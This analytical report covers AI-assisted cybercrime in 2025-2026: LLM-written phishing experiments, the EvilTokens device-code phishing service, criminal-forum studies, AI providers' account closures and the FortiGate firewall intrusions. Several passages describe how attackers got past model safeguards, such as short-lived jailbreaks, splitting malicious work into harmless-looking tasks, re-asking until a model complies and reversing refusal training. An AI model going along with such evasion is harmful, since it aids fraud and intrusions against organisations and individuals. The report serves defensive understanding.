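| What they expected | phishing within the next few weeks | "targeted marketing emails" |
| Where personal details came from | a web search for the email address | a sign-up survey and a web search |
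| Model that wrote the personalised emails | a small open-weight model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Clicks on generic email | 3.7% to 4.1% | 12% |
| Clicks on automated personalised email | 10.0% | 54% |
| Clicks on human experts' email | 24.2% | 54% |

Volunteers who have just described their field of study and agreed to receive emails are more likely to click on an invitation to a research project than employees who have been told to expect phishing. The control email's higher click rate also suggests these recipients were less suspicious. Heiding and colleagues made the control email from real spam but had to soften the text until mail programs accepted it, so it represents spam that can get past a filter rather than average spam.

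Each group had only about 25 people, so the 12% was three people. The true rate for the automated emails could be from about 35% to 71%. The experiment is good evidence that personalised emails beat this control email, but it can't show that automated emails are as good as an expert's.

The experts' result is also less reliable than it looks. They wrote one email about an interdisciplinary project for the whole group, whereas the researcher in Braunschweig wrote a new one for each person. A formatting error also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Recipients clicked the link in 72% of those emails and in about 38% of the others. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, but without the error the experts might have done worse than the model.

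Models had improved since an earlier experiment by the same group. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), emails written by GPT-4 got 30% to 44% of recipients to click, while emails that followed an expert method got 69% to 79%. The samples were again small, and Heiding and colleagues changed both the model and the way they collected personal details between the two experiments. Much stronger models are now available, so both experiments probably understate what an attacker could do.

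Language models can also help detect phishing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that it would rarely block legitimate mail. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten would be useless to a mail provider, yet it would have a 15% chance of making no mistakes on 18. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that screening 1,000 emails cost at least $3. At that price, checking the 14 billion spam messages that Gmail blocks each day would cost $42 million a day, so a provider would have to use the model only for messages that cheaper checks couldn't classify.

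### From a click to a payment

Neither experiment measured fraud. A person who clicks may still close the page, refuse to enter a password or call the bank. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable, but they had no data on how many clicks lead to a payment. They instead used the share of visitors to legitimate online businesses who buy something, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%, and assumed that each successful attack earns $136.

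If 54% of recipients click and victims pay at the median rate, an automated email earns about $1.72. It costs about five cents and takes a minute of someone's time. Less favourable figures would remove the profit. Only one in 376 visitors to Storm's pharmacy tried to buy anything, less than half the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues considered. If phishing victims paid as rarely, and clicked at the 10% rate from Braunschweig, an email would earn about 3.6 cents and cost about four, including one cent for replacing web domains after filters block them.

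The two estimates differ almost fiftyfold, so you can't tell much about profit from a click rate alone. Pharmacy customers aren't a good model for fraud victims, though, and a criminal who gets into a company's mailbox may steal far more than $136.

### Phishing by subscription

Criminals can rent all of this instead of building it. EvilTokens, a service rented through Telegram, offered phishing emails, web pages, hosting and customer support in one package. It launched in February 2026 and cost $1,500 to join, plus $500 a month (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*).

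Its main method was device code phishing, which exploits a way of logging in on televisions and printers. Normally, the device shows a short code, and its owner types it into a Microsoft web page on a phone or computer. In the attack, the criminal starts the login and sends the victim an email that leads to the code. The victim enters the code on Microsoft's real website and completes any second security step. Microsoft then issues the criminal a token, which is a digital pass to the account. The criminal never needs the password, and the token can keep working after the victim changes it.

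mnemonic's *EvilTokens* notes that security companies had tracked device code attacks for years. The codes expire after 15 minutes, and many victims opened the email too late. EvilTokens avoided this problem by requesting a code only when the victim opened the phishing page. Microsoft reported that the campaign succeeded more often than traditional device code attacks, and credited automation and on-demand codes. At least part of the improvement therefore came from ordinary programming, not better writing.

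EvilTokens also used AI to write the emails, and buyers got both improvements without having to understand either. Roberts (2026), in *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*, reports that the sellers took in about $1.1 million from more than 700 cryptocurrency addresses between October 2025 and June 2026. That is an average of at most about $1,600 per address, close to the joining fee, although Roberts gives a much lower price, $100 to $300 a month. Some of the payments came before the launch and may have been for other products.

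The service also relied on the reputations of legitimate services, as spammers had done with Blogspot and link shorteners. IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026) describes links that passed through the redirect services of well-known security companies. The criminals' logins came from Railway, a legitimate service for running web applications, so Microsoft's risk scores didn't flag them.

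The security company Huntress noticed hundreds of logins from the hosting company Railway in March 2026, when one wave of attacks hit 344 organisations in 16 days. Huntress blocked Railway's addresses for more than 60,000 customer organisations, which prevented over 600 incidents, according to IT Security Guru. The attackers moved to another host within days. Their hosting came with the phishing package, so one seller could probably make the change for all its customers, whereas a phisher working alone would have had to notice the block and find a new host.

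### What grew by 1,380%

Many news reports on EvilTokens repeat that device code phishing grew by 1,380%. The figure comes from Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*, which compares the attacks Huntress observed among its own customers from July to December 2025 with those from January to April 2026. An increase of 1,380% means 14.8 times as many attacks. The second period is two months shorter, so if Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold.

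The figure covers a single method of phishing, whether or not the attacker used EvilTokens or AI. It doesn't measure total phishing, AI-written email or money lost. Huntress' summary gives no starting number, so the rise could have been from 10 attacks to 148 or from 1,000 to 14,800. New customers or better detection could have contributed to the rise, but hardly enough to explain its size.

ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026) cites another widely reported figure, from the company Push Security, which found 37.5 times as many web pages for device code phishing in early 2026. One campaign can use thousands of pages, so the number of pages can rise much faster than the number of victims.

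Huntress also found that no two emails in the March wave were identical. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports this as a sign that the attackers used AI to personalise messages. Storm's messages also differed from one another, so variety alone is weak evidence. The March emails also matched the recipients' work, which is stronger evidence. Construction firms, for example, received fake bid proposals.

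### Reading the victim's mail

EvilTokens' most important use of AI may have come after the break-in. Its software could summarise and translate a victim's mail, look for discussions of payments, work out who could approve a transfer, and draft a message to that person imitating someone they trusted. Microsoft told Greig that this work used to take criminals days or weeks and now took minutes.

Business email compromise has been a targeted attack because someone had to do this reading for each victim. If software can do it, the attack becomes scalable. Automation could also change which emails are worth sending. In the earlier example based on Herley's argument, only the absurd email was profitable, because each person who replied but never paid cost the scammer $20. If a model handled the correspondence and the cost fell to $1, the absurd email would earn about $47,000 and the believable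 one about $85,000, so scammers would have good reason to abandon their crudest stories.

It is still unclear whether EvilTokens' customers made more money. Microsoft linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised mailboxes at over 10,000 organisations. An attacker with access to a mailbox still has to get a fraudulent payment through, and the company's bank or a suspicious colleague may stop it. The sellers' income works out at roughly $90 per mailbox. Buyers presumably hoped to earn more than that, but some may have lost money.

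RedVDS, another criminal subscription service, cost $24 a month. Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026) shows that cheap services can do serious damage. But the total doesn't show how many attempts the criminals made, or how much they would have stolen without AI.

### Closing one seller

In September 2026, British police arrested two men on suspicion of running EvilTokens and released them on bail, while Microsoft seized 50 websites. According to Roberts, the sellers were by then preparing tools for attacking Gmail accounts. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* describes a more sophisticated version of the existing product than earlier reports did, with seven layers of protection against analysis by security researchers.

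Buyers could get the same method from four other services listed in KnowBe4's *Device Code Phishing is Surging*. Taking down a service may achieve little. Microsoft and the European police agency Europol disrupted one of the four, Tycoon2FA, in March 2026, but it was running again within weeks and had added device code phishing to its older methods. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026) acknowledges that criminals often switch to another service when they lose one, but argues that repeated takedowns raise their costs.

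Organisations can do more against this method by changing their own settings. Most employees never need to log in with a device code, so an administrator can switch the feature off for them. The criminal then couldn't get a token from those employees this way, however the email was worded and whichever service the criminal had paid for.

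## Cybercrime forums and AI providers since ChatGPT

The sellers of EvilTokens built AI into a product that other criminals could rent. To find out how common this is, researchers have read criminals' posts on public forums, and AI companies have investigated accounts that misused their models. The researchers mostly found small-time criminals who gained little from AI, while the companies describe a few attackers who gained a great deal.

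### Reading 97,895 forum threads

The main study of the forums is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas. They searched CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. The search was deliberately broad, and a single post with the word "model" could bring in a whole thread, so many of the threads probably have little to do with AI.

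A topic model, a program that groups similar texts, sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Two researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics. A small language model selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary words and AI writes it.

About 80% of the threads that the language model picked were relevant, but on their own they would have made coding seem far more important than it was, because the researchers had told the model to look for coding. The other samples turned up uses of AI that were more common but didn't appear in these threads. The topic model was also unreliable, failing to assign 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI to any topic. The close reading is therefore better evidence than the counts.

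### Old schemes on a larger scale

Hughes and colleagues found that forum members mainly used AI in schemes that already depended on volume, such as romance scams, social media bots and low-quality websites that earn advertising money from Google searches. Each attempt earned very little and most people failed, so these schemes needed automation long before ChatGPT. Members now used language models to write text for the websites and conversation for the bots. They still had to do a lot of editing by hand, often to earn a few hundred dollars a week.

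People who ran advertising websites could tell how well their sites were doing from their traffic and income. From 2024 they complained that both were falling, and blamed chatbots and the AI summaries that Google had put above its search results. Many adapted by using AI to produce more pages to make up for earning less from each, much as spammers had responded to better filters by sending more mail.

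Romance scammers also complained about AI. Some thought lonely people now talked to chatbots instead, and others thought victims had become suspicious of anything automated. A few forum members recommended having a real person deal with fewer customers at higher prices, the opposite of a mass attack. When others discussed making money from AI-generated influencers, one member bet that 4,995 out of 5,000 people who tried it would fail.

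The clearest response to a defence was forum members' use of language models to make their bots' behaviour look more human to platforms that check for automation. Hughes and colleagues consider the evidence for this good, but point out that forum members had been disguising bots for years and that doing so still took considerable manual effort.

AI made much less difference to hacking. Members who could already program saved time on routine code, while beginners often couldn't tell what was wrong with the code they got. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability or to make malware harder to detect. One member explained how to use AI-written encryption to get malware past Windows' built-in antivirus program. Another replied that malware like this would make a security analyst's job easy.

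Some sellers offered "dark AI", chatbots such as WormGPT that supposedly had no restrictions. Many people asked for free access, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with the chatbots. The apparent developers of one eventually admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. Hughes and colleagues report that earlier research examined 212 criminal AI services and found only eight underlying systems, so most of the sellers were evidently repackaging the same few products.

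### Two scenarios and how criminals learn

The paper's title names two extreme scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents run most of a criminal business, so one person could buy a "crime gang in a box" and operate it almost alone. In the "vibercrime" scenario, criminals use AI for coding and office work, and more beginners join in with fragile software they don't understand. The organisation of the business hardly changes.

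Hughes and colleagues saw modest signs of both. Forum members had adopted coding assistants much as ordinary programmers had, and people running large networks of bots and websites had moved a little closer to full automation. EvilTokens is closer to a gang in a box than anything they describe is.

In their view, criminals learn mostly from one another. Newcomers start with other people's scripts, ask for help when these don't work, and pick up the community's methods and values. They want company and status as much as information, so a chatbot that explains hacking replaces only part of what a forum offers. Few participants have the money, skill or equipment for original research. Criminals are better at turning existing technology into a business, and when one succeeds, others tend to copy the method instead of looking for a better one.

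If this is right, mass attackers improve mainly by copying and buying, and only occasionally through their own trial and error. The average skill on a forum is then a poor guide to how fast an effective method could spread.

### Other studies of criminal forums

The criminologist Benoît Dupont co-authored a smaller study of 160 threads collected by security companies. As Hughes and colleagues summarise it, forum members mostly tried to use mainstream AI tools or get around their restrictions, and had very little success with custom-made criminal tools. Both studies found too much scepticism to fit a simple model of diffusion, in which a technology spreads steadily from early adopters to everyone else. Their agreement is reassuring because different people collected the data, but both studies relied on forum posts, so they could have missed the same people.

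*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examined fraud on Dread, a dark web forum, and found AI terms in only 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments. About 62% of these mentions were in the hacking section. Fraudsters there seldom discussed AI, but they may still have used it. Someone who sells phishing pages has no reason to mention that ChatGPT wrote the text. By April 2025, AI was writing at least half of the spam that Barracuda's filter caught, so attackers can use a tool routinely without discussing it much on forums.

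*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that forum members shared techniques and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Hughes and colleagues also saw members turn to open-weight models, but thought these were generally much less useful than the mainstream chatbots. The two findings are compatible, because people can share techniques and scripts widely before these produce good results.

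### How far to trust the forums

Hughes and colleagues probably missed little on the forums. One of them read more than 20,000 additional discussions, so even a practice that appeared in one thread in 1,000 would probably have turned up several times. The more serious problem is that the most successful criminals may not post there. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups, but argue that a real advance would have led someone to sell tools or guides on the forums. EvilTokens is a partial counterexample, since its sellers used Telegram.

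They also interpret a lack of discussion in two ways. Threads about using AI to write articles peaked soon after ChatGPT appeared and then declined, which they take as a sign that people had solved the main problems and had less to discuss. When they find few threads about AI in hacking, they conclude that little was happening. Both interpretations may be right, because the article writers had reported successes before their threads declined and the hackers hadn't. But a low number of threads, on its own, could mean either that a method has failed or that everyone already knows how to use it.

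Forum posts can also lag behind practice, and AI models improved greatly after 2025. Hughes and colleagues therefore extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. The original collection averaged about 2,600 threads a month, and the extension added about 11,000 for each extra month it covered. Interest in AI probably rose steeply, although the search could also have picked up older threads with new replies, or forums newly added to the archive.

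From January 2026, forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for coding in large numbers. They still used it mainly for ordinary programming, and beginners still complained that they couldn't get it to work. Many announced projects they had finished with AI, then complained that nobody would pay for them. Prices for freelance coding fell. Hughes and colleagues describe AI's help with coding as a "new baseline" rather than a way to make more money. When every seller can write software faster, competition may remove most of the profit, though victims could still face more attacks.

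This update rests on weaker evidence than the original study. A language model picked at least 548 of the 575 threads the researchers read, and this kind of selection had previously exaggerated the importance of coding. A separate count of threads that mentioned Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the growth was real, but the sample can't show how coding compared with other uses. Hughes and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of major disruption to hacking up to the middle of 2026, and models have improved again since then.

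### What an AI company can see

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer hosted models, which customers use through the company's own service. The company can usually examine customers' prompts and the model's answers, and can look for accounts that share infrastructure. Like Gmail, it can observe many attackers at once, but it sees them earlier, while they are preparing an attack rather than when their messages arrive.

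Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains this difference for influence operations, which use fake accounts or news sites to sway public opinion. A social network usually notices an operation once its posts are circulating, whereas Anthropic may see someone choosing targets and drafting the posts. After the operators publish, Anthropic has to rely on outside research to learn whether anyone paid attention. The same must be true of phishing emails, since their writer doesn't need to tell the model how many people clicked.

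An AI company can see much more when the attacker has the model carry out the attack. If Claude runs commands on a victim's network, Anthropic can see which ones succeed. Attackers also sometimes tell the model about their failures. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons apparently had a test launch fail, and asked Claude about the cause within hours.

AI providers cannot see all misuse of their models. Some services keep no record of conversations, and at least one operator used such a service to hide its customers' requests. Attackers also steal API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model at the owner's expense, so their requests seem to come from a legitimate customer. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. Each company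 then sees only part of the operation.

A request can also look harmless on its own. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian operator, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks. Anthropic had a similar problem with a Russian buyer of military goods, whose requests for price quotes and supplier lists looked like those of any purchasing department.

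### Closing accounts and updating safeguards

Anthropic may begin an investigation after a tip from outside or an alert from a classifier, a program that checks requests for signs of misuse. It then looks for other accounts belonging to the same people, closes them, and builds new detectors from what it learned about their behaviour. It also shares information with other companies and governments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) says every operation the company disrupts helps it refine its defences. Google uses classifiers for its Gemini models, builds protections into the models and closes accounts.

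Unlike Facebook, which hid its responses from phishers, an AI company can't hide a refusal or a closed account, so the attacker can start looking for a way around it immediately. But the attacker may not know which request or connection led the company to close the account.

The best outside evidence that the updates work comes from the forums. Hughes and colleagues found that members could bypass chatbots' safeguards fairly easily at first. From late 2024, members complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week, and by 2026 the methods had become much more elaborate. A method that lasts a week has to be replaced about 50 times a year, which is a heavy burden for someone whose scheme earns a few hundred dollars a week. People with a method that still works have good reason not to post it, so the complaints may exaggerate the difficulty. Hughes and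 colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, still thought safeguards clearly made large-scale misuse harder.

### What banned users did next

Some operators returned after AI providers closed their accounts. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further. The operator also changed the platform to use more permissive models for requests that Claude would probably refuse. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had also returned and had used ChatGPT to write instructions for what appeared to be other companies' video models.

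Other users moved to weaker models. One researcher's work on a dangerous virus kept triggering the safeguards on Anthropic's better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest ones for several weeks. Anthropic estimates that these models provided much less help than a stronger one would have. Such displacement favours the defender as long as those models really are less useful.

Attackers can get around account closures by using stolen keys. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political organisations. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When a company cancels a stolen key, the attacker loses no money and can move on to the next one, so defence depends on how quickly the key's owner or the AI company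 notices the theft.

Small-time criminals have more trouble replacing an account they lose, because they may be cheated when they buy another. The forums have a busy market in AI accounts, but Hughes and colleagues noticed a sharp increase in 2026 in sellers who took money for access to Claude that didn't exist. Anthropic also found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their passwords.

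These cases can't show how often closing accounts works. The company may detect users who return, but it can't tell those who give up from those who return unnoticed.

### The cases that companies publish

AI companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Its August 2025 report also concentrated on sophisticated cases, which Anthropic presented as examples of how AI lowers the barriers to serious cybercrime. Companies may want to look vigilant or to show how capable their models are. But Anthropic did publish several failures of its own safeguards, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

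A larger set of cases has a similar bias. In June 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had closed for malicious hacking over the previous year or so, and concluded that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It included only accounts with enough detail to assess. An attacker who lets AI run a whole break-in leaves far more detail than one who asks for a single script, so the sample probably overstates how common advanced use is.

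Google's reports describe rapid change. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. In May 2026, the group wrote of "industrial-scale" use and reported the first case in which it believed someone had used AI to develop attack code for a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker had planned to use the code widely, but Google may have prevented this. Hughes and colleagues had found no credible claim of such a discovery on the forums, which suggests that the forums are a poor place to look for the most capable attackers.

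The ShinyHunters cases are the strongest evidence that AI can make a mass attack more effective. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that the developers had left inside. Such searches were possible before AI, but a person had to work out what each password or key opened and how to find valuable data in an unfamiliar system. According to Anthropic, the attackers left much of this work to Claude, and one data theft took only a few hours. If each one takes less work to follow up, attackers have reason to pursue more of the passwords and keys they find.

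Anthropic also argues that AI lowers the cost of each attack without changing the potential gain much, so attackers can profit from targets that weren't worth the trouble before. None of the hacking cases it describes relied on an entirely new technique. But ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, so its affiliates are poor evidence of what a beginner could achieve with the same tools.

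A Russian espionage group went further and automated its own learning. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote and retested any that was caught until the products no longer detected it. Malware authors have long done this by hand with public scanning services. Automating it could remove the advantage defenders gain from each new detector, because attackers may find a way around the detector before it reaches many customers. A seller could offer the same process to cheap, high-volume attackers, although this group was not one of them.

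Anthropic also found a high-volume operation that had very little effect. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news websites. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and promoted them with more than 300 fake accounts on X. Most of the articles Anthropic found attracted hardly any real readers, though Anthropic closed the account early and the agency might have found an audience later.

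## The 2026 FortiGate intrusions and the spread of stronger models

In early 2026, beginners on criminal forums were still complaining that they couldn't get AI-written code to work. During the same weeks, an attacker of modest skill used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The main source is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (February 2026), a report by Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS. AWS found the attacker's files on a publicly accessible server, including attack plans, stolen configurations, source code and notes on failed attempts, so it could see much more of this campaign than defenders usually can.

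### Six hundred firewalls in 39 days

A firewall controls the traffic between a company's network and the Internet. FortiGate firewalls also let employees connect to the network from outside. Administrators manage them through a login page, which some owners leave open to the whole Internet. Between 11 January and 18 February, the attacker scanned for these pages and tried common passwords. This worked on firewalls that had a weak or reused password and didn't require a second login step. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had used a flaw in the firewall's software.

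Each firewall's configuration file contained employees' passwords in recoverable form and a map of the network. With these, the attacker could log in as an employee, look for the servers that manage user accounts and, at several companies, copy every user's login data. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as extortionists often do before they encrypt a company's files, because a victim without backups is more likely to pay. AWS doesn't report any ransom demands.

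The attacker used AI at every stage.

| Stage | What AI contributed | What limited the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Step-by-step plans, with estimates of time and chances of success | The attacker struggled when conditions differed from the plan |
| Getting in | Scripts to manage mass scanning and connections | Only weak passwords without a second login step worked |
| Reading stolen files | Scripts to extract and sort passwords | No difficulty reported |
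| Exploring a network | A program to map the network and rank targets | The program failed in unusual conditions |
| Spreading further | Advice from a second AI service on a particular victim | Many targets had fixed the relevant flaws |

In one case, the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into the systems they still couldn't access.

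The techniques were well known, and many of the attack programs were free ones that security testers also use. AI wrote the code that connected them and tracked the results. AWS thought that such a large and varied set of tools would normally come from a well-funded team, but one person or a very small group had made it.

### What happened at better-defended targets

The attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. The notes describe targets that had installed the relevant fix, had closed the necessary port or ran a version without the flaw. At one company the attacker broke into, the notes describe the most important systems as "well-protected". The AI services supplied correct commands, but the attacker couldn't work out why an attack had failed or think of another approach, and usually moved on to an easier target.

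AWS's report contains no evidence that the attacker improved during the campaign. AWS gives only the total number of firewalls compromised, an average of about 15 a day, and doesn't say how many the attacker tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether it rose. Some victims owned several of the firewalls, so there were fewer than 600 victims. The attacker got quick, accurate feedback and recorded it, but seems to have used it mainly to choose easier targets. Someone had written versions of the mapping program in two languages, but AWS doesn't say whether the later one worked better. The campaign's five and a half weeks may also have been too short for the attacker to learn much.

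This campaign mainly illustrates buying, one of the four routes from volume to effective attacks. The attacker paid AI companies for planning and programming skills that a criminal would once have needed to learn, hire or buy from a specialist. Because these skills were good and cheap, the attacker could do more harm for the same money. Unlike the sellers of EvilTokens, these companies didn't want such a customer and could close the account. But the attacker used at least two of them, so losing one account would probably have caused only a short delay.

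Luck determined which companies the attacker got into, and more attempts produce more break-ins even without more skill. The added risk falls mainly on companies with weak passwords, which attackers might otherwise have overlooked for years. A company with a strong password and a second login step already had almost no chance of being broken into this way, so more attempts barely change its risk.

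AWS caught an attacker who left unencrypted plans and passwords on an open server. A more careful person with the same AI services might have done just as much damage without leaving such files for investigators to find. The campaign is therefore good evidence of what a careless attacker could do in early 2026, but other attackers may have been doing more.

### Later intrusions in 2026

Several later cases resemble this one. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a beginner who broke into 14 companies while AI agents did nearly all the work, but who left serious holes in his own operation. That month, the security company Huntress investigated an intruder who logged in with stolen credentials and then ran an AI-written script to map the network. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion*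 (2026), the script still contained a placeholder server name, and its title ended in "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions hadn't worked. The script was still hard for antivirus software to recognise because nobody had used that exact script before, an advantage that malware authors had long gained from automatic repacking.

Attackers relied more heavily on AI agents in the second half of the year. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported on a criminal who used a team of agents to steal thousands of credentials. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had reportedly used agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50 each. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) gives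 the researchers' estimate for the whole campaign as $5,000. The IBTimes UK headline implies that the attacks were more sophisticated than those of a "script kiddie", a novice who runs other people's programs, but this doesn't show that the hacker was more skilled than a novice.

Fifty dollars is far too much to spend on a spam recipient but very little to spend on a break-in. The figure is the cost per successful break-in, so it includes what the agents spent on sites they couldn't breach. If one in 20 breached websites yielded data worth $1,000, the hacker would break even. Nobody has published what the hacker earned.

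Attackers can also get the agents ready-made. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an attack tool that comes with dozens of agents, so its users don't have to build what the FortiGate attacker had to assemble script by script.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of attacks involving AI, listed 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack on its own or with limited human direction in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). Companies and journalists may have become more eager to report such cases, and only 57 of the 289 incidents since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers. But a change this large probably reflects a real shift from using AI to write scripts to using it to run attacks.

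### Better tools without better attackers

An attacker who learns nothing can still succeed more often as the AI model improves. The effect can be large because breaking into a network takes many steps, and their probabilities of success multiply, as with Lohn's layers of defence. If each of k independent steps succeeds with probability s, the whole attack succeeds with probability s^k.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. With that many steps, small improvements in the reliability of each one greatly increase the chance of completing the whole attack.

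| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 32 succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the whole attack becomes about 21 times as likely to succeed, even if the attacker types the same request. These figures only illustrate the principle, because real steps differ in difficulty and an agent can retry one that fails. The FortiGate attacker got stuck when a step failed and neither the attacker nor the AI could find another way. A model that could find one itself would remove much of that limit.

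Models have improved considerably since that campaign. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete the 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a more secure simulated network in every completed run, although its designers hadn't deliberately included a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so a criminal using the public service wouldn't get the same help.

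These gains spread more easily than an attacker's own learning. A spammer who discovers a better trick has good reason to hide it from competitors, and may take it with them when they quit. A better model is available to every customer on the day of its release, including inexperienced attackers. But defenders can also test the model to find out roughly what it can do, which they can't do with a criminal's private discoveries.

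### How far open-weight models lag behind

The strongest models are hosted, and open-weight models follow some months later. The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index. In October, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Among hosted models, GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, and the best had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

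In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made a similar comparison, using 70 short tasks as well as simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026, tested a newer Chinese model on three networks with stronger defences.

| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model it roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
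| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index in October | GLM-5.3 | between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

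AISI measures the lag from the hosted model's release to the open-weight model's release, whereas Epoch AI counts back from the date of its comparison, so its figure grows until someone releases a better open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Three groups with their own tests therefore agree on a lag of four to seven months.

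Open-weight models have lagged less in general ability than in hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. The lag in hacking isn't reliably growing or shrinking. AISI had measured it at six to ten months for models released in most of 2025, so it narrowed by the middle of 2026 and has stayed roughly the same since.

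A lag of this size would matter to an attacker like the one behind the FortiGate campaign. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the best models available during that campaign on AISI's short tasks, and by June the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well. An attacker with the same skills could then have run a similar campaign without an account that anyone could close. If the lag holds, open-weight models will be able to break into a network like AISI's hardest by about mid-2027.

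Open-weight models are also cheaper. A long attempt on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus. On the short tasks that DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.5 always solved, DeepSeek's cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices, so a criminal's costs might differ.

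### Why nobody can withdraw a downloaded model

The developer of a hosted model can check requests and close accounts because every request goes to the developer's computers. A downloaded model is a file that the attacker runs on their own or a rented machine, so the developer never receives the requests and has no account to close. The developer may train the model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it, but AISI notes that someone with the file can often reverse this training easily. AISI didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when the model occasionally refused a task, asking again a few times was enough. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software.

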